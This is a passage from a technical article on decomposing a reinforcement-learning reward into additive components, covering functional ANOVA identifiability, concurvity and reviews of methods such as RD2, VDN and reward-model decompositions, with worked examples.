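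$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2),$$

so the separate effect of $x_1$ can be positive or negative in the same function.

The usual condition is that every term must average to zero over each of its variables while the others stay fixed. Write $M_v$ for the average of $R$ when the variables in the subset $v$ are fixed and the rest vary independently. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, give the formula for the term of a subset $u$:

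$$R_u = \sum_{v \subseteq u} (-1)^{|u|-|v|} M_v.$$

For example, $R_x = M_x - M_\varnothing$ and $R_{xt} = M_{xt} - M_x - M_t + M_\varnothing$. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (Park, Kong and Kim, 2025) uses a theorem that every function has exactly one such expansion for a given distribution.

With equal weight on all states of the grid, only two of the eight terms are nonzero. $R_{xt}$ is 1.92 when the agent is on the treasure and −0.08 otherwise, and $R_{xm}$ is −1.92 when the agent is on the monster and 0.08 otherwise.

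Now let each head $i$ see a set of variables $S_i$, and let its error be $z_i$. Since $z_i$ depends only on the variables in $S_i$, its expansion contains only terms for subsets of $S_i$. The errors add up to zero in every state, and the zero function has only zero terms. So for every subset $u$, the terms must cancel among the heads that see all of $u$:

$$\sum_{i:\, u \subseteq S_i} z_{i,u} = 0.$$

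Conversely, any terms that cancel in this way give a split that fits. The heads that see every variable in $u$ can therefore divide the term for $u$ among themselves in any way. If only one head sees all of $u$, that head must contain the whole term. If no head sees all of $u$, the model can fit only if the term is zero in the total.

The rule holds when every combination of the variables' values occurs. If $k_u$ heads see all of $u$ and variable $j$ has $n_j$ values, the number of free numbers is

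$$\sum_{u:\, k_u \ge 1} (k_u - 1)\prod_{j \in u}(n_j - 1).$$

In the grid, the heads on $(x,t)$ and $(x,m)$ share only the empty subset and $x$, which contribute $1$ and $24$, for a total of $25$. Two heads that take all three variables as input share all eight subsets, which gives $(1+24)^3 = 15{,}625$, as before.

| The treasure head sees | The monster head sees | What can move between them | Free numbers |
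|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | Any function of the state | 15,625 |
| Agent and treasure | Everything | Any function of the agent's and treasure's cells | 625 |
| Agent and treasure | Agent and monster | Any function of the agent's cell | 25 |
| Treasure relative to agent | Monster relative to agent | A constant | 1 |

The case in the second row is easy to create by accident. If one head receives all of another head's inputs, it can absorb that head's entire output. Suppose an energy head receives only a car's speed, while a safety head receives the speed and the distance to the next car. The safety head can then absorb the entire energy component. Only the part of the safety component that depends on distance, alone or together with speed, is uniquely determined.

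*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) shows how misleading this can be. Its example uses two yes-or-no variables, with a separate term for each and a third term for the pair. Four of the paper's models look contradictory but have identical outputs. This is possible because a reward of 1 when both conditions hold is the same as a reward of 1 for each condition, minus 1 when at least one holds. Only the second version has separate rewards for the individual conditions.

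### Teams of agents with one reward

The same ambiguity arises when several agents cooperate and receive a single team reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) approximates the team's Q-function by a sum of heads, one for each agent, and trains the heads on the team reward alone. Head $i$ sees only agent $i$'s observations and action, so when each agent maximises its own head, the agents together maximise the sum. In two-player maze tasks, this method beat both a single learner that controlled all the agents and separate learners that each received the team reward.

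Their motivating case is a reward that is a sum of one part per agent, as when each player scores its own goals. But they do not require the heads to be the Q-functions of those parts, or of any particular reward.

Suppose for a moment that every head sees the full state $s$ as well as its own agent's action $a_i$. The heads then share the state and nothing else, so by the rule above, any function of the state can move between them. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) prove the matching result in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*. They study learning in rounds, where each round fits the sum of the heads to a target $y$, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. When there are $n$ agents, the heads that fit best are

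$$Q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid s, a_i] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid s] + w_i(s),$$

where the $w_i$ are any functions that add up to zero in every state. The averages are over the actions of the agents in the data.

The formula needs two assumptions. First, the agents that collected the data must have chosen their actions independently of one another, given what they observed, with every action having a positive probability. This gives the data the product form that the rule requires. Second, each agent's observation must reveal the complete underlying state. Wang and colleagues argue that a general formula is unlikely without either assumption, because it would also solve a broad class of least-squares problems that have no known closed-form solution.

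For example, suppose there is one state and two agents choose between A and B. Agent 1 earns 1 for A, agent 2 earns 3 for A, and B earns nothing. The totals are 4, 1, 3 and 0 for AA, AB, BA and BB. If both agents choose at random, the formula with $w_i = 0$ gives agent 1 values of 1.5 and 0.5, and agent 2 values of 2.5 and −0.5. The gaps between A and B are correct, at 1 and 3, but agent 1's values are 0.5 too high and agent 2's are 0.5 too low, because setting $w_i$ to zero divides the state's average value of 2 equally between the agents.

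Wang and colleagues say that $w_i$ can be ignored because it changes neither the sum nor the action each agent prefers. This is right for choosing actions, but not for working out how much each agent contributed, which someone would want to know when deciding which robot to replace.

A free function of the state is less harmful here than in the grid. The heads here are Q-values, and adding $w_i(s)$ to them has the same effect as shaping. In the grid the heads are rewards, and adding $c(x)$ to a reward also changes the value of every action that leads to $x$.

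The formula also covers targets that are not a sum of one part per agent, but the heads then depend on how the agents acted when the data was collected. Suppose the team earns 1 only if both agents choose A. If both chose at random, agent 1's head is 0.5 higher for A than for B, but if agent 2 chose A nine times out of ten, the difference is 0.9. Neither number is agent 1's true contribution, because the reward has no part that belongs to agent 1 alone.

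The assumption about observations shows that two heads can share information even when their input lists have no variables in common. For example, two agents may see the world through different cameras. If each camera image reveals the underlying state, two images can occur together only if they come from the same state. Linking the images that occur together then produces a separate part for each state, and each part has its own free constant. These constants make up the function $w_i(s)$. Anything that both heads can work out from their inputs therefore counts as a shared input for the split.

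### Correlated inputs

Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It occurs when a function of one head's inputs equals a sum of functions of the other heads' inputs on all the data, $h_i(x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j)$. We can then add any multiple of $h_i$ to head $i$ and subtract the same multiple of $h_j$ from each other head $j$ without changing the total. The careful robot is a case of perfect concurvity, since its speed is slow or medium exactly when the ground is ice or gravel.

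A match that is close but not exact can also cause trouble. Suppose the robot drives slowly on the road in one step out of 10,000. The data then link the two parts, so only one constant is free. But if the constants of the two parts are wrong relative to each other by 5, the mean squared error is only $25/10{,}000 = 0.0025$, and training could easily stop with that error still there. This is a problem of accuracy, so more data on slow driving on the road would fix it.

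In a prediction example, Zhang and colleagues generate an outcome from three variables, one of which is nearly the square of a fourth. Networks that use the correct three variables have a typical error of 0.528, and networks that use the fourth variable instead have 0.539. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 accounts for most of both errors. Both kinds of network predict about equally well but attribute part of the outcome to different causes.

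They also describe a remedy that Siems and colleagues proposed in 2023. It adds a penalty to the training loss for heads whose outputs are correlated. With $D$ heads, the penalty is

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{2}{D(D+1)}\sum_{i<j} \big|\operatorname{Corr}(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j))\big|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. If two inputs are identical, the penalised model uses only one of them, and nothing in the data favours either choice. Zhang and colleagues also found that heads trained with this penalty can remain dependent in nonlinear ways even though their correlation falls.

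The careful robot shows a more serious problem, because the penalty is large for the true split. The robot drives faster where the ground is better, so its true progress and safety components have a correlation of about 0.91 when the six totals in its table are weighted equally. Among the splits that fit, the penalty is smallest when the first part's constant is about 2.11 or −2.11, which makes the correlation exactly zero.

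| Constant in the first part | Slow, medium, fast, top speed | Ice, gravel, grass, road | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 0.91 |
| +2.11 | 3.11, 4.11, 3, 4 | −5.11, −4.11, −1, 0 | 0 |
| −2.11 | −1.11, −0.11, 3, 4 | −0.89, 0.11, −1, 0 | 0 |

One of the preferred splits rewards medium speed more than top speed. The other rates gravel as safer than road, and ice as slightly safer than grass. The penalty would be evidence if the designer knew that the true components were uncorrelated in the data. Designers usually have little reason to expect this, because an agent that pursues several goals at once tends to make their rewards rise and fall together.

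A stricter approach removes from one head everything that another head's inputs can predict. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) show in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* that the result is a different quantity from the true effect. Their motivating case is a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. A scan reveals a person's sex, which is correlated with misuse for social reasons, so the network may attribute a higher risk to any brain that looks male. If $f_X$ is the true effect of the scan and $Z$ is sex, removing everything that $Z$ predicts leaves

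$$f_X(X) - \mathbb{E}[f_X(X) \mid Z],$$

which lacks any real effect of the scan that differs between the sexes on average. Applied to the robot, it would subtract the average progress for each type of ground. Driving fast would then count for 0 on grass and −0.5 on the road, although its true progress reward is 3 on both.

Their results are more encouraging when the inputs are correlated but neither determines the other. In simulations, a network that learned the effects of an image and a covariate together found the true effect of the image, but only with enough samples, because a flexible network can match almost any function of the covariate on a limited number of images. Training the earlier layers on separate data and then refitting only the last layer, with a penalty on large weights, needed fewer samples because a less flexible model can match fewer functions of the covariate.

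### Mean-zero constraints

Recent additive networks deal with the ambiguity by imposing the mean-zero condition of the functional ANOVA expansion. The network of Park, Kong and colleagues builds each term from pieces that satisfy the condition automatically, and *SCAN* rearranges the terms after training. Lengerich and colleagues do the same for models built from decision trees, repeatedly moving the average of each row and column of an interaction table into the simpler terms until all the averages are zero.

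These constraints make the answer reproducible. Park, Kong and colleagues compared their network with two earlier additive networks on nine data sets, measuring how much each network's terms changed when the training data and starting weights changed. When the networks used terms for single variables and pairs of variables, theirs was the most stable on all nine. The comparison doesn't measure whether the terms match components that were originally summed, because those data sets contain none.

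For most statistical uses, the expansion is all that is needed. Lengerich and colleagues define an interaction as the variation that no smaller set of variables can explain, so the expansion is correct by definition. But a reward that a designer wrote as a sum has true parts. Suppose the designer put a penalty of 1 for standing in a marsh cell into the monster component. Apart from a constant, this penalty appears in the term $R_x$, but the expansion does not show whether it came from the monster component, the treasure component or both, because both can depend on the agent's cell. A rule that divides $R_x$ equally between the heads gives half the penalty to the treasure component.

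Like the centring rule described earlier, the expansion depends on the distribution of the inputs. Suppose there is no marsh, and the treasure is in the top left corner in half of the episodes and equally likely to be in any of the other 24 cells in the rest. The agent and the monster are still equally likely to be in any cell. Being in the corner then earns more on average, so $R_x$ is about 0.92 there and −0.04 elsewhere. This looks like a bonus for visiting the corner, which the designer never wrote. The treasure term $R_{xt}$ is 1 when the agent is in the corner with the treasure and −1 when it is there without it, instead of the true 2 and 0. Only the difference of 2 matches the true component.

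To assign the leftover function to its owner, one needs further information, such as component labels in the right cells.

### When the model also chooses the inputs

So far we have assumed that the designer chooses what each head sees. Some methods, including Lin and colleagues', learn what each head should see during training, and a later section covers what their training objectives can achieve. A related result for images might seem to make the designer's choice unnecessary.

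Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study images that are sums of one image per object. The model observes only the summed image, not the hidden variables that determine it, such as the positions of two balls. It learns an encoder, which turns the image into blocks of numbers, and a decoder, which turns each block into an image and adds these images up. They prove that if the model reconstructs every training image perfectly, then under certain conditions each learned block corresponds to one true object, though the order of the blocks and the coordinates within each block may differ. The learned image of each object is also correct, except for an added constant image. These constant images add up to zero, like the offsets for heads with separate inputs.

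The data may leave out many combinations. In one experiment, the training images never showed both balls in the upper half, but the model could still generate such images. On a scale where 100 means the learned variables match the true ones, the model scored 91.5, compared with 70.6 for an otherwise similar model without the additive structure. Both models reconstructed the training images well. As with the robot, the possible positions had to form one connected region, and the scores fell when they did not.

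The theorem's conditions prevent it from applying to a reward. First, the decoder must be one-to-one, so that every image comes from exactly one setting of the hidden variables. A total reward fails this condition, since 14,425 of the 15,625 states in the grid have a total of 0. Second, the object images must change nonlinearly enough that, at every setting, the first and second derivatives of the image with respect to the hidden variables are linearly independent vectors. Two objects with one hidden variable each have four such vectors, two of first derivatives and two of second derivatives, so the image needs at least four pixel values. With a single reward, each vector has only one entry, and no two such vectors can be linearly independent. Third, the theorem does not cover discrete variables, such as cells in a grid.

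A scalar example shows that nonlinearity alone doesn't help. Let the total be $p^2 + q^2$, with one true component for each variable. For all $p$ and $q$,

$$p^2 + q^2 = \Big(\frac{p+q}{\sqrt{2}}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{p-q}{\sqrt{2}}\Big)^2.$$

If $p$ is 3 and $q$ is 1, the true components are 9 and 1, and the alternative components are 8 and 2. A model with two heads that chooses one number as the input to each head can fit the total equally well with either pair of components, or with the pair from any other rotation of $p$ and $q$. If the designer instead fixes the inputs as $p$ and $q$, the split is unique except for a constant that can be moved from one component to the other.

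An additive decoder could still help prepare the inputs. If the observations are images that meet the conditions, it could find separate variables for the agent, the monster and the treasure, and the designer could then choose which variables each head sees. The heads would still share the agent's position, so $c(x)$ would remain free.

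## Can a training objective find the true split without component labels?

Without component labels, a modeller can still add loss terms that favour some splits of the total over others, and keep the split that scores best. This recovers the designer's components only if they score best among all the splits that fit the total. Training on the total cannot show whether they do, because two designers who divide the same total differently produce the same training data. The method will be wrong about at least one of them, so every such objective relies on an assumption about how designers write rewards.

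An objective that treats all the heads alike can at best recover the right components in an unknown order.

### Rewards that an agent can collect separately

Grimm and Singh assume that an agent can collect each component without collecting the others. Let $\pi_j^*$ be the best policy for head $j$ alone, and let $U_i^{\pi_j^*}(s)$ be the return that this policy earns from head $i$, starting in state $s$. Their objective, which training maximises, is

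$$J_{\text{disentangled}} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i^*}(s) - \sum_{i \neq j} U_i^{\pi_j^*}(s)\Big].$$

The first sum is what each head's policy earns from its own head, so a head that is zero everywhere adds nothing to it. The second sum is what the policies earn from one another's heads. Head $i$ outputs a positive share of the total, $e^{F_i(s)}/\sum_j e^{F_j(s)}$, where a network computes the numbers $F_i(s)$.

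For example, a delivery robot might choose once between two routes. Route A earns 1 for delivery and 1 for driving quietly. Route B earns 2 for delivery and 0 for driving quietly, so both routes have a total reward of 2.

| Split | Head 1 on A, B | Head 2 on A, B | Earned from own head | Earned from other head | $J_{\text{disentangled}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True components | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
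| Half and half | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything in one head | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One route per head | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The two trivial splits score lowest, as intended. But the split that assigns each route's reward to a single head scores highest, and it is wrong because route A's reward has two components.

Grimm and Singh prove a general version of this. They call a split saturated if, in every state with a reward, one head receives all of it. Under certain conditions, the split that maximises their objective is saturated. To see why, hold the policies fixed. The first sum is then

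$$\sum_s R(s)\sum_i \mu_i(s)\,p_i(s),$$

where $p_i(s)$ is head $i$'s share of the reward in state $s$ and $\mu_i(s)$ is the discounted number of visits that its policy makes there. This is linear in the shares, so for a positive reward it is largest when the head whose policy visits most often takes everything. Retraining the policies can only raise the sum further.

The two sums add up to the total reward that all the policies collect, so the objective equals twice the first sum minus that total. Retraining therefore raises the objective unless it also raises the total by more than twice the gain in the first sum, which the theorem's conditions rule out.

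This objective increases when a policy runs into another head's penalty, because it subtracts the reward the policy earns from that head, and that reward is negative. With the true components of the Monster-Treasure task, the objective would increase each time the treasure policy hit the monster. Grimm and Singh's experiments do not test this, because their grid has only positive rewards and they clip the Atari rewards to between 0 and 1.

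Their grid is 5×5 with a reward in each corner, and the agent jumps to a random square whenever it reaches one. With two heads, the method divided the grid into halves. With three, it put the two top corners in one head and gave each bottom corner its own. With four, every corner had its own head. The environment was the same each time, so the differences in grouping came from the number of heads the experimenters chose. Even with a fixed number of heads, different splits can score equally well. If all four corners give the same reward, the grid looks identical after a quarter turn, so dividing it into left and right scores exactly as well as dividing it into top and bottom.

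Training did not always reach the best score. Of three four-head runs that Grimm and Singh picked to illustrate the problem, one put all four corners in a single head, one put three corners in one head and the fourth in another, and one separated them all. If a head becomes zero before its policy has learned to collect anything, the policy has no reward to learn from, and the head can stay at zero. Grimm and Singh reduced the problem by giving extra weight to the heads whose policies earned least. The saturation theorem assumes equal weights, so it does not strictly cover these runs. They also trained four decompositions for each experiment and kept the one with the highest score.

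On three Atari games, with between two and eight heads, average saturation ranged from 0.940 to 0.995, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one head takes everything. This is good evidence that the optimiser achieves the objective, but a wrong split can also be fully saturated, like the one in the delivery example. The paper's pictures suggest that the heads mostly divided the reward by place, with each head giving reward in its own region of the screen. That split would not match the original components if the designer had rewarded two different achievements in the same region.

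### Splitting the distribution of returns

Grimm and Singh's method has to run every head's policy from the same starting state, so it needs an environment that can return to a chosen state on demand. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, removed this requirement. They built on distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole probability distribution of the return instead of only its average. Each head outputs a distribution for its own part of the return, called a sub-return. If the sub-returns $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent, the distribution of their sum is the convolution

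$$P(Z_1 + Z_2 = v) = \sum_k P(Z_1 = k)\,P(Z_2 = v - k),$$

and the network trains on this combined distribution. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that sub-returns usually depend on one another, but a version that modelled the dependence performed much worse.

The distribution of a summed return contains more information than its average, but it generally does not determine the parts. Adding 5 to every value of $Z_1$ and subtracting 5 from every value of $Z_2$ leaves the sum unchanged. If the parts are independent and normal, the variance can also be divided in different ways, because the sum is normal and both means and variances add. For example, a return with mean 3 and variance 4 could consist of parts with means 1 and 2 and variances 1 and 3, or means 0 and 3 and variances 2 and 2. It could also consist of one part with mean 3 and variance 4 and another that is always zero.

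The method uses a finite list of possible returns, but this does not remove the problem. Suppose the return is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. It could be the sum of a part that is 0 or 1 and a part that is 0, 2 or 4, or the sum of a part that is 0, 1 or 2 and a part that is 0 or 3, with each part's values equally likely. The first part averages 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

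The independence assumption can also rule out the true split. If a robot loses exactly as much for safety as it gains for progress on every run, its total return is constant. Independent variables can add up to a constant only if each is constant, so the heads cannot represent true sub-returns that vary between runs. Limits on the heads' outputs can also rule out the true split. In the experiments, the total return could range from −10 to 10, so with two heads each sub-return had to lie between −5 and 5. This keeps offsets small, but it would also exclude a true component with a return of 8.

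To avoid trivial splits, Lin and colleagues add a term that drives the heads' policies apart. For each pair of heads, the term measures how much the distribution of the total return differs between one head's best action and the other's. Training increases this difference, which is zero wherever the two heads have the same best action. But the true treasure and monster components often have the same best action, for example when the way to the treasure also leads away from the monster. In such a state, a wrong split in which one head's best action is to walk into the monster scores better on this term than the true split.

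The experiments covered six Atari games, with two or three heads and three random seeds per learning curve. The method learned faster than Rainbow, the strong single-head algorithm it was built on. Removing the separating term made the learning curves noticeably worse.

The evidence about the components themselves comes from observing how the heads behave. In Seaquest, a submarine earns points by shooting sharks and rescuing divers. One head accounted for most of the reward near the surface, where the submarine delivers divers and refills its oxygen, and the other for most of the reward from shooting sharks. When each head controlled the submarine alone, the first stayed near the surface, while the second went after sharks and soon ran out of oxygen. The heads had clearly learned something about the game, but there is no comparison with the true values of the two sources.

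The rewards in this analysis are also uncertain. Lin and colleagues compute each head's reward for a step as $Z_i - \gamma Z_i'$, where $Z_i'$ is the sub-return from the next state, and they call these rewards arbitrary. If one sub-return is too high by $e(s)$ and the other is too low by the same amount, the errors in their step rewards are $e(s) - \gamma e(s')$ and $\gamma e(s') - e(s)$. These errors are equivalent to potential shaping of each component, with potentials $-e$ and $e$ respectively.

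### Heads that see as little as possible

The RD2 objective instead assumes that each component depends on few variables. The information a head uses is measured by the entropy of its variables, which is larger for variables that can take more values. A component's minimal sufficient sub-state is the lowest-entropy set of variables that predicts the component as well as possible. Lin and colleagues define a good split as one in which no head's sub-state is contained in another's and the total entropy of the sub-states is as small as possible.

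This definition excludes both trivial splits of the Monster-Treasure reward. The half-and-half split gives both heads the same sub-state, and a head that is zero everywhere has an empty sub-state, which every other set contains. In the 5×5 grid, the shared-input rule from the previous section requires some head to take both the agent and the treasure as input, and some head to take both the agent and the monster. If a single head took all three, its sub-state would contain the other head's. With two heads, the permitted choice with the fewest inputs is therefore the pair of input sets that the true components have.

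But it does not select the right functions. With these inputs, as the previous section showed, any function $f$ of the agent's cell can be added to the treasure head and subtracted from the monster head. The sub-states and their entropies are the same for every $f$, so all these splits satisfy the definition as well as the true one does. Lin and colleagues discuss a similar case, which they call trivial, where one head outputs the total plus $f$ and the other outputs $-f$. The definition excludes that case because the second head uses only the agent's cell, which the first head also uses. That reason does not rule out $f$ when each head also contains a true component.

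The number of heads also matters. A NeurIPS reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper asked whether a spare head would output zero. The definition rules this out, because the head's sub-state would then be empty. A third head in this task would need an input that neither of the others uses in full, such as the monster's column together with the treasure's column. It would then output a reward that is not one of the true components, and the other heads would cancel it.

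The algorithm approximates the definition with three losses. A mask $m_{i,l}$ between 0 and 1 multiplies variable $l$ before head $i$ receives it, and $\hat{s}_i$ is the masked state. The losses are

$$L_{\text{sum}} = \Big(r - \sum_i g_i(\hat{s}_i, a)\Big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{mini}} = \sum_i \log \sum_l m_{i,l},$$

$$L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i \neq j} \log \sum_l \max(m_{i,l} - m_{j,l},\, 0),$$

and training minimises a weighted sum of them. $L_{\text{sum}}$ makes the heads fit the total and $L_{\text{mini}}$ shrinks the masks. $L_{\text{div}}$ is lower when each head has an open mask where the other's is closed. In an alternative version of $L_{\text{div}}$, an extra network tries to predict head $i$'s output from head $j$'s inputs, and the loss falls as its error grows.

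None of these losses changes with $f$, because the sum and the masks stay the same. In the alternative version, the extra network also receives the agent's position, so it can predict the added $f$ and its error doesn't change. The heads also receive the agent's action, so $f$ may depend on that too.

A mask also hides little from a neural network unless it is exactly zero, because the network can undo a mask of 0.01 by multiplying the variable by 100. Yet $L_{\text{mini}}$ falls whenever a mask shrinks, even if the mask never reaches zero. Another reviewer questioned whether the entropy formulas behind these losses were valid, and still had doubts after the authors' reply.

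### Close to the truth, with errors that cancel

On the Monster-Treasure task, RD2 received the coordinates of the three objects and the total reward. Each head's mask converged to the right variables, and Lin and colleagues report that the error of both heads fell to about zero. They also give the predictions for one example of each situation. The table shows these predictions, along with errors calculated from their figures.

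| The agent meets | True treasure, monster | Predicted treasure, monster | Errors of the heads | Error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treasure | 2, 0 | 1.85, 0.13 | −0.15, +0.13 | −0.01 |
| The monster | 0, −2 | −0.14, −1.86 | −0.14, +0.14 | 0.00 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0.11, −0.15 | +0.11, −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Both | 2, −2 | 1.92, −1.84 | −0.08, +0.16 | +0.08 |

This is an impressive result for a model trained without component labels. In the last row, the total is 0, the same as when the agent meets neither object, but the heads still come within 0.16 of the true components, 2 and −2.

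The two heads' errors have opposite signs in every row and nearly cancel. Their mean squared errors are about 0.015 and 0.021, while that of the total is about 0.002. If the heads' errors were unrelated, we would expect about 0.036 for the total. There are only four examples, but we would expect this pattern from training that corrects only errors in the sum. The treasure head is too low in three rows and too high in one, so the errors are not a constant offset. They could depend on the agent's position and action, or come from masks that had not closed completely.

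The heads probably came so close to the truth, even though the objective allows any $f$, because they started near zero and the true components are mostly zero. This is an inference that Lin and colleagues do not test, but a simplified model supports it. Suppose each head has the right inputs and stores a separate number for each combination of them, with all the numbers starting at 0. Gradient descent on the squared error then ends at the split with the smallest sum of squared numbers. In the 5×5 grid, that split consists of the mean-zero heads from earlier sections, so the treasure head is 0.08 too low everywhere and the monster head is 0.08 too high. The signs of these errors match three of the four rows in the table.

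The same model splits the reward less accurately when either condition fails. If the treasure head starts at 5 and the monster head at −5, the treasure head finishes at 6.92 and 4.92, and the total is still exact. Suppose instead that the heads start at 0 but the monster component includes the marsh penalty of 1 from the previous section. When the agent is in the marsh and meets neither object, the treasure head outputs −0.58 and the monster head −0.42, so more than half of the penalty appears in the wrong component. One reviewer asked how sensitive RD2 is to its initial conditions, and judging by this model, it could be very sensitive.

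### Atari results

For Atari games, where the input is an image, Lin and colleagues let the mask depend on the state so that it can follow moving objects. This weakens the restriction further, because a mask computed from the whole image can itself reveal what it is supposed to hide, for example by changing slightly whenever the monster is near.

In UpNDown, the agent earns 2 for jumping on another car and 3 for hitting a flag. In the two examples shown for cars, the first head output 1.68 and 1.98, and in the two for flags the second head output 2.85 and 2.78. In Gopher, the agent earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. Here the separation was weaker:

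| Event in Gopher | Total reward | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a hole | 0.15 | 0.12 and 0.11 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| Catching a gopher | 0.8 | 0.21 and 0.24 | 0.61 and 0.59 |

Lin and colleagues describe the first head as predicting the reward for filling holes, but in these examples it predicts about twice as much reward for catching a gopher. An agent that maximised this head could therefore chase gophers. In both games the two events also give different rewards, which may help a model tell them apart.

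RD2 then trained a separate Q-function for each head and chose every action by their sum. It started more slowly than Rainbow because the heads were still inaccurate, but then overtook both Rainbow and the earlier distributional method. Each curve averages three seeds. One reviewer doubted the size of the gain, noting that tuning on a few unusual Atari games can give results that don't carry over to the rest. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the authors replied.

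### Newer objectives

Several recent papers apply similar ideas to reward models for language models. A reward model scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, usually after training on pairs of responses that people have compared. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the score into a part that depends only on the response and a part that depends on both the prompt and the response. Because both parts depend on the response, adding any function of it to one part and subtracting it from the other leaves the score unchanged.

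Mao and colleagues first state their goal as two conditions on information. The preferences of the prompt-related part should contain no information about the preferences that remain after averaging over prompts, and the prompt-free part should contain no information beyond those. They then show that a useless split satisfies both conditions. If one part always favours the first response by an infinite margin and the other always favours the second, neither part's preferences ever vary, so neither contains any information. To exclude this, they require the prompt-related preferences to be as varied as possible. One solution sets the prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ between two responses so that

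$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $\Delta r(x)$ is the full gap for prompt $x$ and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns a gap into a probability.

Only one value of the prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ solves this equation, but it depends on the prompts in the data set. If the gap is 3 for one prompt and 1 for another, and both are equally common, $\Delta r_2$ is 2. If the first prompt is three times as common, $\Delta r_2$ is about 2.56, although the reward model is the same. The solution is therefore a normalisation, like centring each head at zero. That is enough for the paper's use of it, which is to choose training examples on which the reward model relies less on the response alone.

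*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extracts many heads from comparisons without labels for separate qualities. The method represents each response by a list of numbers from a language model and subtracts the rejected response's list from that of the preferred one. Principal component analysis then finds perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most, and each direction becomes a head.

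With a small Gemma model, the best of the first 100 heads judged 96.4% of humour comparisons correctly, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary single-head reward model. The test set had a little over 80 examples, but the best of 100 heads guessing at random would reach only about 64%. On safety, the best head did slightly worse than the single-head model, at 74.5% compared with 75.9%. The researchers used labelled benchmarks afterwards to find out which head matched which quality. Head 9 was the best for humour and tied for best on user-friendliness, so one direction can represent more than one quality that people would list separately. People's preferences need not be perpendicular in a language model's internal representation.

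*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* has the narrower aim of separating features that should determine the reward from those that should not, such as a response's length or its flattery of the user. The reward head takes only the first group as input, and an adversarial term removes information about the reward from the second. One head predicts the whole reward, so the method does not need to divide it between two.

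*LOD* (2025) returns to reinforcement learning, with several agents that each receive their own reward. It models the agents' rewards at time $t$ as $\mathbf{R}_t = \Gamma\mathbf{F}_t$ plus noise, where $\mathbf{F}_t$ contains $K$ hidden objectives and $\Gamma$ contains each agent's weights on them. Several observed rewards per step provide more information than one total, but for any invertible matrix $A$, the weights $\Gamma A$ and objectives $A^{-1}\mathbf{F}_t$ fit equally well. Identifying the true objectives therefore depends on the constraints that *LOD* places on the factors.

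### Faster learning does not need the true split

Most of these methods aim to make agents learn faster, and even a wrong split can do that. An agent that chooses actions by the sum of the heads' Q-values has the same optimal policy for every split whose parts add up to the observed reward. How fast it learns depends on how easy each part is to learn.

When the reward terms are known, learning a separate Q-function for each one can help. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains agents on a sum of many terms, and finds that separate Q-functions reduce the variance of the learning signal and make training faster and more stable. *SLAC* (2025), which trains real robots, also gives each Q-function only the parts of the action that its reward term depends on, which prevents it from learning accidental correlations with the other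 parts. Lin and colleagues likewise suggest that RD2 may learn faster because each head depends on only part of the state. Moving $f(x)$ between two heads that both see the agent's position adds no inputs to either, so it need not slow learning much.

Grimm and Singh also let a new agent choose among the heads' policies instead of the game's basic actions. In Seaquest and Assault, this agent learned faster at first but finished with a lower score than an ordinary agent, because it could only combine the heads' existing behaviours. When they changed these games to give reward only in one region of the screen, the new agent still learned faster and its final score was competitive.

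Lin and colleagues also propose RD2 for systems whose users need an explanation, such as recommender systems. The free function would matter there because a customer could receive different explanations for the same recommendation. If two heads both see the customer's age, any part of the score that depends only on age can move from one head to the other.

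## Which labels or extra observations recover the components?

If two designers split the same total differently, no training objective can distinguish their splits, but observing one component's value at an input where the splits differ can. For example, when the agent in the 5×5 grid is on both the treasure and the monster, the total is 0, so a label of 2 for the treasure component implies that the monster component is −2. In general, if $K-1$ of the $K$ components are labeled at an input, subtracting those labels from the total gives the last component. With fewer labels, part of the split remains undetermined. If three components total 4 and one is labeled 3, this implies only that the other two sum to 1.

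### How many labels are enough

If every head can output any number for any input, a label determines the components only at the labeled input. Each label in the grid removes one of the 15,625 free numbers, so the components are identifiable only with a label in every state. A thousand labels in randomly chosen states would leave 14,625 free numbers, and on average they would include fewer than two of the 25 states in which the agent meets both objects. A neural network trained on these labels might be close to the truth in the other states, because networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, but it could be wrong there and fit the data just as well.

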